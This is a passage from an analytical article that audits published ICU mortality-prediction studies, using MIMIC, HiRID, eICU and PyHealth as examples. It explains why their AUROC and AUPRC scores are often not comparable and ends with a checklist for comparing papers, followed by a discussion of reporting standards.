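| Wu (0.578) and any of the others | No | Different outcome |

### Two studies that dropped patients without notes

Zhang et al. and Bakumenko et al. both removed stays without usable notes from the benchmark's test set, which cut it by about a quarter. The death rate stayed near 11%, so that figure alone doesn't reveal the change in patients. But the remaining patients seem harder to rank by risk of death. SAPS-II, a fixed formula, scored 0.777 in the benchmark and 0.756 in Zhang et al.'s test set. If both teams calculated it the same way, the difference comes from the patients.

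Zhang and colleagues give conflicting accounts of where they got their baseline, an LSTM with an AUROC of 0.825. In the text, they say they reran the benchmark's code on the smaller test set, but in a table caption they attribute the score to earlier literature. The text is probably right, because no learned model in the benchmark paper scored below 0.848. If they had copied the standard LSTM's published score of 0.855, their own model with notes (0.845) would have looked worse than a model without them.

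The two most nearly comparable scores in the audit come from Zhang and colleagues and Bakumenko and colleagues. Their test sets must share at least 1,665 stays and probably share far more, though the death counts show that they aren't identical. The scores differ by 0.046. Judging by the published intervals, a gap of about 0.03 would be significant even if the test sets had no patients in common.

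That doesn't mean the transformer gets more out of the notes. Each team also tested an LSTM on the 17 variables alone:

| | Zhang: AUROC | Bakumenko: AUROC | Zhang: AUPRC | Bakumenko: AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without notes | 0.826 | 0.855 | 0.391 | 0.485 |
| With notes | 0.845 | 0.891 | 0.464 | 0.565 |
| Gain from notes | 0.019 | 0.036 | 0.073 | 0.080 |

The AUROC gap between the two teams was 0.046 with notes and already 0.029 without them. Adding notes raised both teams' AUPRC by nearly the same amount. Their LSTMs were also quite different. Zhang and colleagues used 128 units without dropout, while Bakumenko and colleagues used two small layers with dropout.

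Bakumenko and colleagues also compared 24 ways of combining their models and seem to have picked the one with the highest AUPRC on the test set, although they write that they used the test predictions only for reporting. This probably had little effect on the reported scores, because averaging the same two models' predictions gave almost the same AUPRC (0.562 instead of 0.565) and a slightly higher AUROC (0.893).

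Zhang and colleagues' significance tests are a bigger worry. Two of their LSTMs have the same AUROC, 0.826, yet they report that one beat the other in 100% of the bootstrap redraws. A real tie would give about 50%. Their intervals look more believable than these percentages. They also report an SD of 0.004 over four folds for the LSTM with notes, far smaller than its test-set interval of about ±0.023.

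### When the baseline comes from another paper

Jang and colleagues took all their comparison scores from earlier papers, and they warn that the scores can't be compared directly because cohorts, variables and windows differ. Their table for death in the hospital nevertheless shows PULSE-ICU (0.880) scoring lower than XGBoost (0.886) and the DuETT network (0.912). The XGBoost score probably comes originally from *DuETT* (Labach, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2023). *DuETT* tested the network on MIMIC-IV and found that it was the only one in the comparison to beat XGBoost, which matches the order of the copied scores.

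PULSE-ICU was at a disadvantage in this comparison because Jang and colleagues trained it on the first 24 hours of each stay and then gave it 48 hours of data without retraining. It may also have had an advantage, because its inputs included 951 types of event. So the table doesn't show whether XGBoost is better or the two are equally good. Running XGBoost on the same folds would have answered that question with little extra work.

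With 48 hours of data, PULSE-ICU's AUROC fell from 0.887 to 0.880, but its AUPRC rose from 0.550 to 0.597. The death rate also rose, from 10% to 11%. Under the bell-curve model, that increase would add only about 0.02 to the AUPRC, so the patients or the inputs must have changed in other ways too.

PULSE-ICU's most impressive result is in HiRID, where it scored 0.927 for death in the ICU after further training on HiRID patients. The scores it was compared with, 0.840 to 0.849, come from van de Water and colleagues, whose 30-hour rule left 12,859 stays. For PULSE-ICU, Jang and colleagues used 31,517 of the roughly 33,000 stays in the database. Many of the extra stays probably ended before the 24-hour window closed, so the model's input may have included some patients' last hours. Jang and colleagues credit the higher score to the network's handling of long, dense records, which may be part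 of the reason. But in eICU, PULSE-ICU beat the best copied score by only 0.004.

Jang and colleagues' comparison on PhysioNet 2012 is fairer, since everyone starts from the same public data. PULSE-ICU scored 0.857 ± 0.003 and the best earlier network scored 0.860 ± 0.014. The ±0.003 is a standard deviation over three seeds, while the ±0.014 may also include variation from different data splits. Either way, the difference between the two scores is too small to show which model is better. The patients come from an earlier version of MIMIC, and therefore from the same hospital in Boston, although Jang and colleagues count them as external data from several hospitals.

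Jang and colleagues divided the pretraining data by ICU stay, so the network could be pretrained on one of a patient's stays and tested on another. Pretraining doesn't use the outcomes, which limits how much this overlap could inflate the score. They don't say whether they kept all of a patient's stays in the same fold for the five folds used to calculate the 0.887.

### PyHealth predicts death in the next admission

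PyHealth's MIMIC-III mortality task uses the diagnoses and procedures of one hospital visit to predict whether the patient will die in the next, according to an older PyHealth page. The documentation page *Tasks* lists it under "Mortality Prediction (Next Visit)", separately from PyHealth's in-hospital mortality tasks. An AUROC of 0.578 would be terrible for predicting death during the current hospital stay, but that is a different task.

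The paper's sample code for MIMIC-IV works the same way. It skips patients with only one admission, goes through the others' admissions in order, and labels each admission with the outcome of the next. For the woman in the earlier example, it would use her March admission for pneumonia to predict whether she dies of heart failure in October. The model gets no data from October, so we should expect a low score.

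The task's cohort is also odd because it includes an admission only if the patient later came back, which nobody knows at discharge, and so leaves out everyone who died in their first recorded admission.

A reader of the paper alone could easily miss this, because Wu and colleagues call the task "mortality prediction" and describe such tasks as finding patients at risk of dying "during hospitalization or within a specified timeframe". They also trained every model without tuning, to show how the software performs with its default settings, so the 0.578 is a poor guide to how well these networks can perform even on PyHealth's own task. The toolkit's best MIMIC-IV score, 0.755, probably isn't an ICU score, since most patients in that database's hospital records never entered intensive care.

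### A procedure for comparing two papers

The checks below start with those most likely to rule out a comparison.

1. Find the exact outcome, in the code or documentation if the paper is vague. If one team predicts death in this admission and the other death in the next, stop.
2. Find the moment of prediction, the data window and the minimum stay. Then check that every input existed at that moment.
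3. Compare the number of test cases and deaths. Zhang and colleagues mention 3,824 test patients in their main text, but the mortality test set, described in an appendix, has 2,119.
4. Look for a yardstick that both teams ran on their own patients, such as SAPS-II. If it scores 0.02 higher in one paper, the patients there are probably easier to rank.
5. Check whether the team reran the baselines on its own test set. Treat a copied score as background, unless it comes from exactly the same test set and task.
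6. Check that no patient is in both the training and test sets, and that the team didn't choose anything by its test score.
7. Work out what the "±" means. For two separate test sets with about 370 deaths each, ignore AUROC gaps below about 0.03.
8. Compare AUPRCs only if the death rates match and both teams calculated the score the same way.

A score can be ruled out because of the model's inputs alone. Ramadan (2025) predicted death in the hospital for 180,640 patients from ICD codes, the standard codes for diagnoses, and got AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.98. The most important codes included "brain death" and "cardiac arrest". Hospitals assign ICD codes after discharge, so a model couldn't have them during the stay. Yet 40.2% of the MIMIC studies in Ramadan's literature review used them to predict outcomes of the same admission. PyHealth's task avoids this problem because it uses codes from one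 admission to predict death in the next, and those codes normally exist by then.

### What happens when reviewers pool the scores

The same mismatches appear in a 2019 review in the journal Critical Care, in which Shillan and colleagues examined 258 studies of machine learning on intensive care data. Only 10 of the 161 studies that validated their predictions used independent data. The median AUROC was 0.83 in studies of 1,000 to 10,000 patients and 0.94 in studies of more than 100,000. Larger training sets may explain some of that rise, but the studies also differed in their patients and in the outcomes they predicted.

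In 2022, Barboi and colleagues compared machine-learning models with traditional severity scores in a meta-analysis in JMIR Medical Informatics. The machine-learning models generally had higher AUROCs, but the studies varied so much that the reviewers warned against generalizing from the result. A 2023 review on medRxiv identified three problems: overused datasets, differences in case mix (the kinds of patients a study includes), and sole reliance on the AUROC.

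A standard meta-analysis of studies that share a test set gives too narrow an interval. Suppose 20 teams test equally good models on the benchmark's test set, and each gets a 95% interval of ±0.019. The meta-analysis would assume the 20 results are independent and give a pooled interval of about ±0.004. But all 20 scores depend on the same 374 deaths, and if their correlation is 0.9, the correct interval is about ±0.018, hardly narrower than a single study's.

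### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI ask for

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for reporting prediction studies. It covers how researchers divided the data for development and evaluation, how they built and tuned the model, how many participants and outcome events each analysis included, and how well the model performed, with confidence intervals. Readers could answer most of the questions in the procedure above from a paper that followed the checklist. However, a team can run a poor study and still satisfy the checklist by describing the study honestly.

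PROBAST+AI, from 2025, is a tool for judging the study itself. It has 16 questions on model development and 18 on model evaluation, all about the participants, predictors, outcome or analysis. The analysis questions cover topics such as sample size and overfitting.

Compliance seems to be weak, though the best evidence mostly predates both documents. Berkhout and colleagues rated the analysis at high or unclear risk of bias in 82% of the studies they assessed. Among the later papers in the audit, Bakumenko and colleagues come fairly close to TRIPOD+AI on these points. They report bootstrap intervals and a calibration analysis, but not the number of deaths. Jang and colleagues report SDs instead of confidence intervals and evaluate their model only by AUROC and AUPRC. Wu and colleagues report neither intervals nor the size of the mortality test set, although theirs is a software paper, which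 has a different purpose.

### Does a fixed task suit any hospital?

A shared benchmark removes most of these problems, but its task may not be one that any hospital needs. A single prediction at hour 48 is little use for a bedside monitor, and a manager comparing units also needs to include patients who died on the first day, before the prediction is made. The best model on the benchmark may not be the best for either purpose.

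Flexible software can make scores easier to compare, but it also lets teams use the same name for different tasks. YAIB lets a team change a cohort rule and rerun every model, and PyHealth lets users define a new task in a short piece of code. PyHealth has nine mortality tasks, and its documentation shows users how to write another, which predicts death in the current admission instead of the next, so two teams could both report "PyHealth mortality" for different tasks.

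The objection is strongest when a hospital is choosing a model to install, because the hospital should then test the candidates on its own task and patients. When researchers are comparing methods, a common test set matters more than a fully realistic task, and a team can report its score on the fixed task next to the score on its own task.

With little extra work, Bakumenko and colleagues could have scored all 3,236 benchmark stays, including the quarter they dropped, and compared the result directly with the benchmark's AUROC of 0.870. Their system already has a fallback for patients without notes, which uses the LSTM alone. They tested it by withholding the notes of patients who had them, and the AUROC was 0.854.
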